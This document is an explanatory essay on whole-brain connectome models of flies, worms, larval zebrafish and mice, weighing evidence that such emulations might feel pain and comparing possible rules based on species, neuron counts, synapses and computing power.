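On 3 September 2026, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published a map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. It contains more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the most neurons in any brain map so far, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. A map of a female's brain and cord already existed. Reconstructing the male map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, and anyone can download it. An earlier preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), sorts the neurons into 11,691 types, whereas the neurons in Shiu's model differ only in their connections.

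Hobbyists started connecting the map to video games within days. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* describes one project that played the shooting game *Doom* and another that played *Super Mario 64*, though its Mario kept bumping into walls. An AI model wrote all the code for the Mario project. Someone else ran all 166,700 neurons inside *Minecraft*. By late September there were hundreds of such demos, including a virtual fly on a computer desktop.

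Some people found this disturbing. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) mentions a Reddit user who suggested that the virtual fly was being tortured. In *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, Webb (2026) thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but still felt "moral queasiness". Webb worries that people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may later treat a cat's the same way. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, but does want people to show some respect.

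Mineault, who writes about neuroscience and AI, replies that nobody has uploaded a fly and that "virtual fly brains are not conscious". Most of the demos whose code Mineault could find don't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly, which plays a rhythm game, had learned only one track and barely used its visual input. In other demos, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome does most of the playing.

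The *Doom* project is the hardest to dismiss. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two PPL101 dopamine neurons. In living flies, these neurons help signal punishment, and activating them while a fly smells an odour can teach it to avoid that odour. The programmer therefore connected damage in the game to something close to the fly's own punishment signal, though this doesn't establish whether anything in the program feels something unpleasant.

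### What living flies and worms might feel

Birch counts the adult fly as a sentience candidate. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) judged six orders of insects against eight criteria, including having pain-sensing neurons connected to brain regions that combine information, responding to painkillers, weighing harm against reward, and learning from harm. Adult flies and mosquitoes met six of the eight, which the framework counts as strong evidence of pain. Birch co-authored the review and helped design the criteria, so it isn't independent support for Birch's classification.

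Two experiments give a sense of the evidence:

- Kaun, Azanchi and colleagues (2011), in *A Drosophila model for alcohol reward*, taught flies to associate an odour with alcohol. The flies later put up with electric shocks to reach the odour, so avoiding shock is not just a fixed reflex.
- Khuong, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Nerve injury drives a heightened state of vigilance and neuropathic sensitization in Drosophila*, removed a leg from each fly and let the wound heal. The flies then tried to escape from warmth that uninjured flies tolerated. The injury had weakened inhibition in the nerve cord, much as nerve damage can in people with chronic pain.

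Neither result proves that a fly feels anything, because an animal could trade off shocks against rewards, or become oversensitive after an injury, without experiencing anything.

Barron and Klein (2016) argue in *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* that the vertebrate midbrain supports basic experience by building a unified picture of the animal's body, surroundings and needs. They say structures in the insect brain, including the one that contains the fly's internal compass, do a similar job, so insects probably have experiences too. The argument depends on the claim about the midbrain. Scientists who think experience requires a cortex, which flies lack, would reject that claim.

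The case for the worm is weaker. It pulls back from harmful chemicals and heat, and it learns. Ghosh, Sanders and colleagues (2016), in *Neural architecture of hunger-dependent multisensory decision making in C. elegans*, found that hungry worms cross a harmful barrier more readily to reach an attractive smell, which looks like a simple trade-off. But Barron and Klein note that a hungry worm does not seem to head for a place where it remembers finding food, as an ant can. They conclude that worms lack the unified picture that insects have. Birch's middle category, investigation priority, seems about right for the worm, since it passes some of the tests in a very simple form.

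### What carries over to the models

This evidence applies to a fly model only if the model has the features the evidence is about. Shiu's and Eon's models have few of them.

The fly brain models can't learn from harm because their connections never change. For the same reason, they can't become oversensitive after an injury, and they also lack the nerve cord where that change takes place. Simulations of the male fly connectome can include the cord, but if their connections are fixed, they still wouldn't change after an injury.

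It is less clear whether Shiu's model weighs harm against reward. Adding a bitter taste to a sweet one weakens the model's drive to feed. Its salt-sensing neurons can suppress a response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as in live flies. This is better seen as two signals adding up in a reflex, since the model has no needs for either taste to serve or threaten. A regulator who relied on a checklist of behaviours would have to guard against counting such results as trade-offs.

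The fly's compass would be a more interesting test. In a living fly, it is a bump of activity that moves around a ring of neurons as the fly turns. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* and the Carboncopies Foundation both ask whether Eon's fly has one, and Eon's technical account doesn't report one. Shiu and colleagues note that a similar model of the compass circuit did reproduce its dynamics, so Eon's fly may be close to having a working compass. That would bring the model somewhat closer to the unified picture of body and world that matters on Barron and Klein's theory, but a compass alone would not provide that picture.

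The neuroscientist Karl Friston would dismiss all these comparisons. He told Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, that inferring experience from a simulation is a category error. Anyone who accepts Birch's argument about emulations can't use that reply, but they don't need it for Eon's fly, which falls well short of the full behavioural profile that the argument requires. The fly shows a few behaviours, and its trained controllers supply most of what makes those behaviours look like a real fly's.

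Mineault's flat denial still goes a little further than the evidence allows, because nobody knows which features of a brain produce feeling. Andregg's "nobody knows" is too agnostic, because not knowing what a fly feels doesn't make every program based on a fly equally likely to feel. A network that starts out with no activity, has no needs and never learns is far less likely to feel anything than the insect it was modeled on.

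In Birch's terms, the current fly models are good investigation priorities but not sentience candidates. They merit investigation because hundreds of people already run them and modellers are trying to add the missing pieces, such as learning and a nerve cord. The case for investigating the existing worm models is weaker, because they copy just parts of an animal that is itself only an investigation priority.

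### Which rules they would break

The ban Birch sketches would catch the fly models if they count as emulations of a fly. Shiu's model has 127,400 of the 139,255 neurons in the female brain map, or 91%, so it just passes the 90% test that Zanichelli and colleagues set for a "whole brain". Including the nerve cord's roughly 15,000 neurons in the total lowers the share to about 83%. The *Minecraft* fly has every neuron in the male map, so it passes whether or not the nerve cord counts. Some hobbyists would therefore already be breaking a ban based on neurons and wiring. A ban that also required realistic activity or behaviour would catch none of the fly models, or at least none has been shown to meet that requirement.

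Eon would find it hard to avoid even the second kind of ban if that ban also covered work with a clear path to a sentience candidate. The company plans to scan a fly's brain and body together, and its stated goal is full emulation.

Under Metzinger's moratorium, the same model could be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, depending on what the researchers intend or knowingly risk. Shiu's team in 2024 wanted to know how flies process taste and touch, so it probably broke no such rule. Eon says publicly that its fly might have experiences, and Wright reports that the company's ultimate goal is a perfect simulation of the human brain, which it believes would be conscious. Under Metzinger's wording, this comes close to admitting a violation. A rival that ran identical software but never mentioned experience would be harder to prosecute, which gives companies a reason not to discuss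 whether their models might be conscious.

Birch's licensing scheme would also cover Eon, but it would be less effective against hobbyists because it refers to companies. Requiring a licence for every fly model run on a desktop computer would be absurd, given how unlikely these models are to feel anything. A sensible regulator would start with projects that add learning or punishment signals to a model of a whole nervous system. Judging by the *Doom* fly, some of those projects will probably come from amateurs.

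Neither the vertebrate line nor a rule that applied only to proven sentience would restrict any of the worm and fly models. Sandberg's principle of analogy would require a judgement in each case, and for now the missing features give good reason to think the models lack whatever feelings a fly has. BAAIWorm and the other worm models would break none of these rules, except perhaps Metzinger's, if their makers believed that worms have experiences and that the models might recreate them.

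A rule against the fly models would be hard to enforce, however it was worded. Eon had not released its code, so one hobbyist, in *You wouldn't SIMULATE a fruit fly?*, rebuilt part of its fly from the company's description in about three days. The wiring diagrams are public, and a single processor thread can run one simulated second of Shiu's model in about five minutes. Lawmakers could still control new maps and better models, but they can't recall the ones people have already downloaded.

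## The larval zebrafish: the first vertebrate

A rule that protected only vertebrates would exempt worm and fly models and first apply to the zebrafish. Brain modellers work with the larva, which is a few millimetres long and has about 100,000 neurons, compared with about 10 million in an adult.

The larva's great advantage is its transparency, which lets researchers watch its neurons light up through its skin. In 2025 it was still the only vertebrate in which they could record most of the brain at single-cell resolution. It also breathes through its skin until about day 15, so it can stay embedded in gel for hours without anaesthetics or paralysing drugs. Ordinary larvae usually become too dark for imaging after a week or two.

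### Forecasting a fish's brain

Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues (2025) turned one such recording into a forecasting test, *ZAPBench*. They held a six-day-old fish's head still for about two hours but left its tail free. Sensors measured how hard the fish was trying to swim, and patterns projected around it moved to match, so it could swim through a virtual world. They tested it under nine visual conditions, including flashes of light, darkness, and drifting stripes that made it swim as if against a current.

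Software picked out 71,721 neurons, and the microscope measured each of them about once every 0.9 seconds. A forecasting model sees either the last four measurements or the last 256 (about four minutes) and has to predict the next 32, or roughly half a minute. Its score at each step ahead is the mean absolute error:

error = (1/*N*) × Σ |predicted activity − recorded activity|

The sum runs over all *N* neurons. The result is averaged over many stretches of recording not used to train the model, and a lower value is better.

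Lueckmann and colleagues compared the trained models with two crude methods. One predicts that each neuron will stay at its recent average, and the other predicts the neuron's average response to the same stimulus earlier in the session. The trained models were mostly more accurate. But when they were given only four measurements and had to predict half a minute ahead, 53 of 120 runs beat the second method.

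Several models that treated each neuron in isolation did about as well as a similar model that could combine information across neurons. A model can therefore score well on this test without accounting for the brain's connections. Since a good score isn't evidence that a model reproduces the brain's causal workings, there is no reason for a rule against emulation to cover these forecasters.

The errors clustered in certain regions, including the pallium, which probably helps with learning and memory. Nobody knows how low the error could go, because even a perfect model couldn't predict the random part of brain activity.

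### The wiring of the same fish

*Fish Fire&Wire*, a joint project of the Janelia Research Campus, Harvard and Google, combines data on neural activity and wiring from a single six-day-old fish, almost certainly the one from ZAPBench. The team recorded the fish's brain activity, then imaged its brain with an electron microscope and matched the recorded neurons to the cells in the images. The images also include blood vessels, the brain's non-neuronal cells, sense organs and connections to muscles, so researchers can trace a signal from the eye to the tail.

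Chen (2026) notes in *Connectivity and dynamics across an entire vertebrate brain* that Francis Crick used almost exactly this kind of dataset in 1979 as an example of "the impossible". Crick meant a dataset for a cubic millimetre of tissue, which is more than ten times the volume of the larva's whole brain.

The map is unfinished, and proofreaders are partway through about 35 person-years of corrections. The project planned to release a fairly complete draft by the end of July 2026. On 3 September, Januszewski and Jain reported that a preliminary version was out, but they still described the fully proofread map as "upcoming". Laboratories that use the early data must agree not to submit papers or preprints before 1 December 2027, so published tests of the wiring against the activity may be more than a year away.

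The draft also casts doubt on the often-quoted estimate that researchers can record about 80% of the larva's neurons. That estimate assumes a total of about 100,000, but Janelia now puts the total for this fish at about 140,000. If that is right, the 71,721 recorded neurons are only about half. Some of the others may lie outside the region the microscope covered. Chen claims matched activity and wiring only for "a majority" of neurons, which fits the lower figure.

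Harvard and Google have a separate dataset called Fish1, from a seven-day-old larva. It has no activity recordings, but it labels many neurons as excitatory or inhibitory. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova, Herrera and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 40,000 cells with such labels. Harvard lets outside researchers correct the map.

The table also includes an older scan by the neuroscientist Fabian Svara's team, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe. European law starts to protect larvae when they begin to feed, which is assumed in the last column to be at six days old.

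| Scan | Age of fish | Size | State of the map | Was the live fish protected in Europe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Svara's team | 5 days | about 100,000 neurons | Automatic tracing finished; proofreading under way in September 2025 | No |
| Fish Fire&Wire | 6 days | about 140,000 neurons | Preliminary release; proofreading under way | Borderline |
| Fish1 | 7 days | 187,053 cell bodies, including the spinal cord | Open to outside proofreaders | Yes |

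The American fish were never subject to European law, of course, but the column shows how the same line would sort them.

### Models of eye movement and swimming

Researchers have already built working models of smaller parts of the fish's brain. One, by Vishwanathan's team in 2024, covers the part of the brainstem that holds the eyes in position. The brain moves the eyes with a short burst of activity, then needs a steady signal to keep them there. This circuit produces that signal by adding up the bursts.

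The team mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in one fish and turned the map into a simple model of firing rates. The strength of the connection from neuron A to neuron B is the number of synapses from A to B divided by the total B receives. If B receives 200 synapses and 10 come from A, the strength is 0.05. Earlier work on neurotransmitters indicated which neurons excite others and which inhibit them.

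Zanichelli and colleagues report that the model, based on the wiring of one fish, correctly predicted how strongly each population of neurons responds to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. The Seung Lab, a brain-mapping group, has put the partial map online.

The other well-known model, simZFish, has a simulated body. Liu's team (2024) built it to reproduce the optomotor response, the reflex that makes a fish swim when everything around it seems to drift, so that a current doesn't carry it away. They used recordings of 3,070 neurons from 12 fish and the behaviour of 38 fish to design a small network in which each unit stands for a population of neurons. Two virtual cameras serve as eyes, and the body has seven segments that push against simulated water. The team also built a robot version, which held its position in moving water using only vision.

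Neither model comes close to emulating a fish. The eye-movement model contains perhaps 3% of the brain's neurons, and simZFish has no individual neurons at all. But a carelessly worded rule on vertebrate emulation could cover both, because each models part of a vertebrate's nervous system and does what the real part does. To avoid requiring licences for models like these, a legislature would need to set a minimum share of the brain, such as the 90% test for "whole brain".

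### Pain in adults and larvae

The evidence for feeling is stronger in adult fish than in larvae. Adult fish have *nociceptors*, neurons that detect damage or the threat of it. Harmful stimuli change their brain activity and behaviour, and painkillers reduce the changes in behaviour. *A Novel Behavioral Fish Model of Nociception for Testing Analgesics* (Correia, Cunha and colleagues, 2011) proposed injecting zebrafish with acetic acid to test drugs for human pain. Stress or the smell of an injured companion can suppress a fish's response to a painful stimulus, as stress sometimes does in mammals. Birch considers the evidence for sentience in fish strong, though he objects to calling people who doubt it "sentience deniers".

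Lopez-Luna, Al-Jubouri and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of stress, fear and anxiety on the nociceptive responses*, looked for similar signs in five-day-old larvae. When they added dilute acetic acid to the water, the larvae swam faster but spent less time moving. (The abstract reports that they slowed down, but the detailed results show the opposite.) Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, removed the effect, which suggests the acid acted through the nerves. But numbing the nerves would also stop a reflex that involved no feeling.

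In the stress experiments, larvae that had just spent a minute out of water showed no clear response to the acid, and neither did larvae exposed to the alarm substance that injured fish release. For the larvae kept out of water, two effects may partly have cancelled out, since the minute in air made larvae slower and the acid made them faster. But cancelling can't explain the time they spent moving, which air and acid each reduced alone but not together. Lopez-Luna and colleagues suspect that stress switches on a system that dampens pain signals, as it does in adults. In mammals that system runs from the brain down to the spinal cord. If the same is true in larvae, their response to the acid would be more than a local reflex.

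Curtright, Rosser and colleagues (2015) found in *Modeling Nociception in Zebrafish* that larvae avoid places that are too hot or too cold, and avoid them more strongly the more extreme the temperature. This too probably involves circuits above the spinal cord. Larvae can also learn. From about day five they get used to repeated harmless stimuli, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention larvae learning to avoid places where they received electric shocks. But the larval stage lasts 30 days, so the results of an experiment on "larvae" may not apply to the five- to seven-day-old fish whose brains researchers scan.

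Chen lists "futility-induced passivity" as one of the tasks for the Fish Fire&Wire fish. In this task, a fish stops trying to swim after its attempts fail to move it forward. This may just be a way for a six-day-old fish to save energy, though many people would read the same behaviour in a rat as something like despair. A full emulation would be expected to copy this kind of behaviour.

Lopez-Luna and colleagues ask whether five-day-old larvae deserve legal protection. They say the answer requires evidence on how the larva's brain processes harmful stimuli, whether the larva learns to avoid them, and whether experiencing them changes what it wants later. Fish Fire&Wire could help answer the question about brain processing by showing where signals from the nociceptors go. A halt that also stopped brain mapping would therefore delay some of the best evidence about whether the halt was needed.

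### The age of an emulated fish

Lopez-Luna and colleagues chose five-day-old larvae partly because European law doesn't protect them, which lets laboratories count them as a replacement for adult fish. If an emulation had the legal status of the animal it came from, brain modellers could avoid the rules by scanning their fish a day or two earlier, before the larvae begin to eat and gain legal protection. Yet nothing in the acid experiments suggests that larvae begin to feel on the day they begin to eat.

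The feeding test would work no better if applied to the emulation itself. A brain model without a mouth cannot feed, so it would never gain protection. If hunting virtual prey counted as feeding, adding such prey to the simulation could change the model's legal status.

Running time is also a poor guide. A model whose connections never change stays six days old however long it runs. If the law added running time to the specimen's age, such a model would count as a 90-day-old adult after 84 days of running at biological speed, or after less than nine days at ten times that speed.

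A model that learns is a harder case, because it gradually diverges from the fish that supplied its wiring. It still wouldn't become an adult, because it would need to grow nearly 10 million more neurons, and none of the models described here grows any. If someone built a model that developed, lawmakers could adapt the European directive's provision for younger animals that a laboratory intends to keep alive past the threshold.

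Some models combine data from several fish rather than copying one. simZFish draws on dozens of fish, and a future model might combine the wiring of the six-day-old with the chemical labels from the seven-day-old. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that a larva's brain can change substantially within days or even hours, so such a mixture might not match a fish of any age.

A sensible rule would start from the age of the oldest fish used to build the model. It would require a new review whenever developers added learning or growth, because either could give the model abilities the fish lacked.

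### Which comes first, the fly or the fish?

Birch doesn't classify larval fish, but he counts insect larvae only as investigation priorities. If the same applies to fish, the larval zebrafish is an investigation priority too, which fits the patchy evidence on pain. His scheme would then rank the adult fly above the larval fish, while a rule that protected only vertebrates would rank the fish above the fly.

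Putting the fly first is odd, though. Barron and Klein argue for experience in flies from a likeness between the fly brain and the vertebrate midbrain, and a larval zebrafish has an actual vertebrate midbrain. If that midbrain already works by day six, anyone who accepts the argument for the fly should accept it for the fish. The fly seems to come first in large part because biologists have run experiments on adult flies, such as testing whether they will put up with shocks to reach alcohol.

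Birch is more cautious about human development. He counts human fetuses as sentience candidates from the start of the second trimester and says this threshold should always follow the earliest scientifically credible estimate. The same policy for fish would probably protect larvae before they start feeding, and it would give the fish at least the same status as the fly.

The ambiguity may not last. *Janelia sunsets rodent work, launches transparent fish project* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Janelia is moving its whole-brain imaging to *Danionella*, a fish that stays transparent as an adult. Flies and larval zebrafish will serve as test beds for the technology. Janelia's announced plan is to record brains, not to emulate them. But if someone later used the recordings to emulate an adult *Danionella*, the emulation would need precautions under both the vertebrate line and Birch's scheme.

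### What a halt at the fish would cost

A rule against emulating fish need not stop anyone from recording or mapping them. It would stop an experiment that researchers can't yet do in any other vertebrate:

1. Take the complete wiring of a fish whose brain activity is already on record.
2. Estimate from each neuron's shape, connections and chemistry how it should behave.
3. Run the whole brain with those estimates, showing it what the living fish saw.
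4. Compare the result, neuron by neuron, with recordings that played no part in building the model.

If the activity matches, the rules used in the second step work in at least one vertebrate, which matters for applying them to brains that nobody can record in full. A mouse can't provide this check. Lueckmann and colleagues note that a well-known competition to predict activity in the mouse visual cortex used data from less than 0.1% of the brain's neurons.

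Checking an emulation against a real fish's brain activity also has limits. The recordings may cover only half the neurons, and calcium signals are about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. A newer method that measures voltage directly can follow individual spikes in 25,000 to 33,000 neurons, but the published data come from one fish. Researchers also can't yet reliably switch single neurons on and off in the larva, so they would often compare patterns of activity without knowing what caused them. Models of single circuits, which a well-drafted rule would allow, could provide some of the same information.

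Even so, an outright ban would be hard to justify. All nine conditions in the ZAPBench recording are visual, and none involves injury or a harmful chemical, so researchers could test a model on them without simulating pain. A licence could allow short runs of those conditions and require a separate review before anyone simulated a harmful stimulus, such as acid in the water.

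## Counting neurons, synapses and computing power

A rule based on species leads to disputes about larvae, the date they start feeding, and models built from several fish. A threshold based on scale would avoid these disputes, and several teams have already run models big enough to show where such a threshold would fall.

### The mouse cortex on Fugaku

In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese partners announced a simulation of the whole mouse cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The model has about 9 million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions.

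Its neurons are far more detailed than those in Shiu's fly model, which treats each neuron as a single point. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side and co-wrote the 2025 report on brain emulation, told GeekWire that each neuron is a tree of hundreds of compartments. The neurons also have 15 kinds of ion channel, according to a Japanese press release, the University of Electro-Communications' *世界で最も精緻な仮想脳シミュレーションの一つが脳研究のあり方を変えようとする* (2025). However, on Neulite's *Publication* page, the makers of the simulation software describe the neurons as "perisomatic". Such models put the active channels near the cell body and treat the branches as passive cables, whereas real branches can produce their own spikes.

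Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. That is fast for this level of detail, since Arkhipov says many such simulations run thousands of times slower than real time.

The model's wiring is much less faithful than its neurons. The team worked from Allen Institute databases of cell types and of the pathways between regions, which don't show which neuron connects to which. Only a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex had been mapped in that detail, so the team had to infer individual connections statistically, and a synapse in the model doesn't correspond to a synapse in any particular mouse.

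The model also can't learn. It lacks neuromodulators (chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits behave) and has only crude sensory input. It leaves out the rest of the brain, including the midbrain, which Barron and Klein consider the basis of experience in vertebrates.

### Networks as large as a human brain

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, which they ran on a supercomputer in Shenzhen. Those numbers are close to common estimates for a human brain. The network comes from brain scans and random numbers:

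1. The software divides the brain into about 20,000 blocks and gives each block neurons in proportion to its grey matter, as measured by MRI.
2. A second kind of scan, which follows water along nerve fibres, sets the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another.
3. The software draws the strength and delay of each synapse at random from a bell curve.
4. The neurons work much like those in Shiu's fly, except that random background input keeps the network active.

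The network's connections never change, because Feng and colleagues think biologists know too little about learning across the whole brain to include it. They ran the network under "normal" and "epilepsy" settings and plotted the firing of 5,638 neurons from four blocks. The neurons fired steadily under the normal settings and in irregular clusters under the epilepsy settings. The team hopes later versions will help screen drugs.

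Zanichelli and colleagues describe two earlier networks of similar size. Lu's team (2024) simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics processors, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. They adjusted the model until its activity resembled brain scans of people looking at pictures. It then predicted people's emotional ratings of images moderately well (a correlation of 0.66). This is weak evidence that the model works like a brain, because a scan combines the activity of huge numbers of neurons, and many different networks could match it.

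Yamazaki's team (2021) simulated only the human cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, and the simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, takes up a tenth of the brain's volume but contains about 80% of its neurons.

Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, are also reaching this range. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, has room for 128 billion synapses and 1.15 billion neurons, about 16 times as many neurons as a mouse has and a fifth as many as a macaque. But Hala Point is hardware rather than a model of a brain, and its users can run networks on it that have nothing to do with animals.

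A detailed monkey model may be closer than one would expect from these numbers. Arkhipov told GeekWire that a simulation of a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku, but he stressed that running a model doesn't make it complete or accurate. Matching a model to a particular person or animal is a further obstacle. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that large spiking models are poorly suited to this, partly because each run takes so much computation.

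### Where two thresholds would fall

Suppose one law covered every model with at least 70 million neurons, roughly the number in a mouse brain, and another covered every model with at least 26 billion synapses, the number in the Fugaku model.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Source of the wiring | Over the neuron line? | Over the synapse line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly brain | 127,400 | about 50 million | Map of a real fly | No | No |
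| Fugaku mouse cortex | about 9 million | 26 billion | Inferred from databases | No | Yes |
| Hala Point (capacity) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | Whatever its users load | Yes | Yes |
| Yamazaki's cerebellum | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Statistics from anatomy | Yes | Yes |
| Lu's human-scale brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Statistics from brain scans | Yes | Yes |
| CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Statistics from brain scans | Yes | Yes |

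The neuron limit would ban all the crude human-scale networks, although none of them copies the wiring of an individual brain. The fly model is the only one in the table that does, and it falls below the limit, so even a perfect emulation of a fly would stay legal.

A laboratory could also easily stay under the line by leaving out the mouse's cerebellum, which has about 52 million neurons, and emulating only the remaining 18 million or so. The emulation would move badly, but it might still feel pain. Doctors have described people born without a cerebellum who are plainly conscious.

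Lowering the threshold to 100,000 neurons would cover the fly but also much routine research. For example, a 2020 model of a small patch of mouse visual cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe, has about 231,000 neurons. Most of them are simple point neurons that surround the patch to make its edges behave realistically.

A synapse threshold would cover the Fugaku model, but only because this example sets the threshold at exactly the model's size. A legislature that wanted to set it at the number of synapses in a whole mouse brain would have trouble finding a reliable figure. The mapped cubic millimetre of cortex contains about 523 million synapses. If all 500 cubic millimetres of the mouse brain were equally dense, the total would be about 260 billion, and a threshold there would exempt both the Fugaku model and Hala Point. Estimates for the human brain run from 100 trillion to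 1,000 trillion.

The number of synapses doesn't rise in proportion to the number of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a comparison in which neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synaptic inputs than neurons in mouse cortex. An emulation also needn't store its synapses. To save memory, CerebroSim can regenerate a neuron's synapses from a random seed when their signals are due, so a law that counted stored synapses would count almost none.

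### How much computing a mouse needs

Lawmakers already use computing power to regulate AI, so they might try the same approach with emulation. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. One petaFLOP/s is a million billion of these per second.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse neuron needs between 0.3 million and 4 million operations for each second of activity. The low figure is for neurons modelled as points and the high one for neurons with five compartments. For the whole brain, running at biological speed:

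70 million neurons × 0.3 to 4 million operations per second ≈ 0.02 to 0.3 petaFLOP/s

At a middling 0.1 petaFLOP/s, a year of running takes:

10¹⁴ operations per second × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10²¹ operations

This is a small amount by the standards of modern AI. A single leading graphics processor could do the arithmetic fast enough, but it couldn't hold the model in memory. The mouse model needs one to two terabytes, and the largest such chip in 2025 had 288 gigabytes, so the laboratory would need at least four to eight. In practice it might need more, because moving data between chips often slows brain simulations more than the arithmetic does.

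The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Emulating the mouse for a year would take about one three-thousandth of that. CerebroSim's human-scale run, at 24.44 petaFLOP/s for about 2,900 seconds, took roughly 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or about 1/140,000 of the threshold.

Lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the Act counts only the computation used to create a model. That suits the Act's purpose, since AI systems trained with more computation tend to be more capable, and capable systems can do more damage. A mouse emulation doesn't pose that danger, and any harm to the emulated mouse would happen while the emulation was running, when the computation isn't counted. Fitting an emulation to recordings might count as training, but a laboratory could fit it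 once and then run it for years. The Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research.

### Running time and copies

A threshold for emulation could instead count every operation used to run the models:

total operations = operations per second of animal life × seconds of life × number of copies

Running three thousand emulated mice for a year would take about as many operations as running one for three thousand years, roughly 10²⁵. Emulations are easy to copy, and El Capitan, an American supercomputer, has more than 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough on paper for between 2,700 and 5,400 of these mice. If the mice could suffer, a bad experiment on all of them would presumably be far worse than the same experiment on one, but a threshold based on the size of each model would treat the two cases alike.

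Unfortunately, the first term in the formula varies enormously with the level of detail. Feng and colleagues cite an estimate of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the Fugaku simulation. Combined with its speed of 32 seconds per simulated second, this works out at about 26 billion operations per neuron for each second of activity, at least 6,000 times the figures used above. A whole mouse at that level of detail would reach 10²⁵ operations after about two months of its own life. (This is probably too short, because most of the neurons missing from the Fugaku model are small cells in the cerebellum.)

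The total also depends on the hardware. Neuromorphic chips do most of their work only when a neuron fires, while ordinary simulations update every neuron many times per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues think neuromorphic chips could cut the number of operations about a hundredfold or more. A laboratory could therefore stay below the limit by buying different chips, without changing how the emulated mouse brain works.

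Counting the simulated time that each animal lives through would be simpler. An emulated mouse that lives through a year would use up one mouse-year, whether the computer took a week or a decade to run it, and ten copies that each did so would use up ten. Simulation software already has to track simulated time, so the laboratory could report this figure with little extra work. The unit would still have to specify a species, so it wouldn't prevent every dispute that counting is supposed to avoid.

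### Does a bigger brain matter more?

The best argument for neuron counts is practical, like the argument for the vertebrate line. Modellers choose how many neurons to simulate and like to advertise the number, and two inspectors with access to the software would probably get the same count.

Some people also think that neuron counts are evidence of how much an animal's welfare matters, which philosophers call its *moral weight*. More neurons might support richer or more intense experiences. The idea also fits most people's view that a mouse's pain matters more than a fly's. And neuron counts are available for many species, whereas nobody can measure how intensely an animal feels.

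Weighting animals strictly by neuron count, though, gives strange results. A human would matter about 1,200 times as much as a mouse, and an elephant, with an estimated 257 billion neurons, would matter three times as much as a human. Most of the weight would come from the cerebellum. It also isn't clear why extra neurons should make pain more intense, because a brain may use them for sharper vision or finer control of movement.

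Even a good measure of moral weight would answer only part of the question. One simple way to combine the parts is:

expected moral weight = probability that the system can feel × its moral weight if it can

A neuron count could help with the second term at most. CerebroSim would score as highly as a human on that term, but its random synapses, fixed connections and lack of a body give little reason to think it feels anything. The neuron count alone shouldn't raise the probability that it does by much. Doubling the number of neurons, which someone could do by changing a setting, shouldn't double anyone's concern.

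Birch warns against judging sentience by brain size and would look instead for markers such as sophisticated learning. He also warns against using intelligence to judge sentience in AI. His example is emulated animal brains, which could be sentient without doing anything impressive. A rule that covered only large or capable systems would probably miss these emulations.

### Counts as a reason to look

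These objections are much more damaging to a ban than to a review. A ban at 70 million neurons would stop work on epilepsy that almost certainly hurts nobody, while allowing a faithful fly. If the same number merely triggered a review, the team behind a network like CerebroSim would have to answer a few questions:

- Did the wiring come from a particular animal?
- Can the model learn?
- Does it have a body, or anything that works like a punishment signal?
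- How much simulated time will it run for, and in how many copies?

The answers for CerebroSim would take an afternoon to write, and a reviewer could approve the model quickly. It would be harder to decide how much biological detail should cause concern, but the reviewer would at least know what the model contained.

The AI Act uses its own threshold in a similar way. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to need closer supervision, but the developer can contest this, and crossing the threshold doesn't make the model illegal. An emulation rule could work the same way, with neurons and animal-years in place of training operations.

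Size should never be the only trigger, because a review that starts at 70 million neurons would miss the fly and the fish. Any model that reproduces most of a real animal's wiring should go to review however small it is, and so should any project that plans to run thousands of copies. The neuron count would then mainly catch very large networks whose makers hadn't thought about sentience.

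## How much biological detail should count

A rule can name a species and set a size without specifying how closely an emulation must match the brain. A crude network with as many neurons as a mouse brain is in some sense a model of that brain, and so is a program that tracks every molecule in it. Researchers have proposed several scales for measuring how much biological detail a model includes, mostly for reasons unrelated to sentience.

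### Levels of emulation

Sandberg and Bostrom give a formal version of the difference between simulation and emulation. They describe a brain with two equations:

*x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

*O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

Here *x* is the brain's state at one moment and *I* is the input it receives. The rule *f* turns each state into the next, and *g* turns a state into output, such as movement. A model simulates the brain if it starts in a similar state, receives the same input and produces the same output to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its states, each matched to a brain state, also follow *f*.

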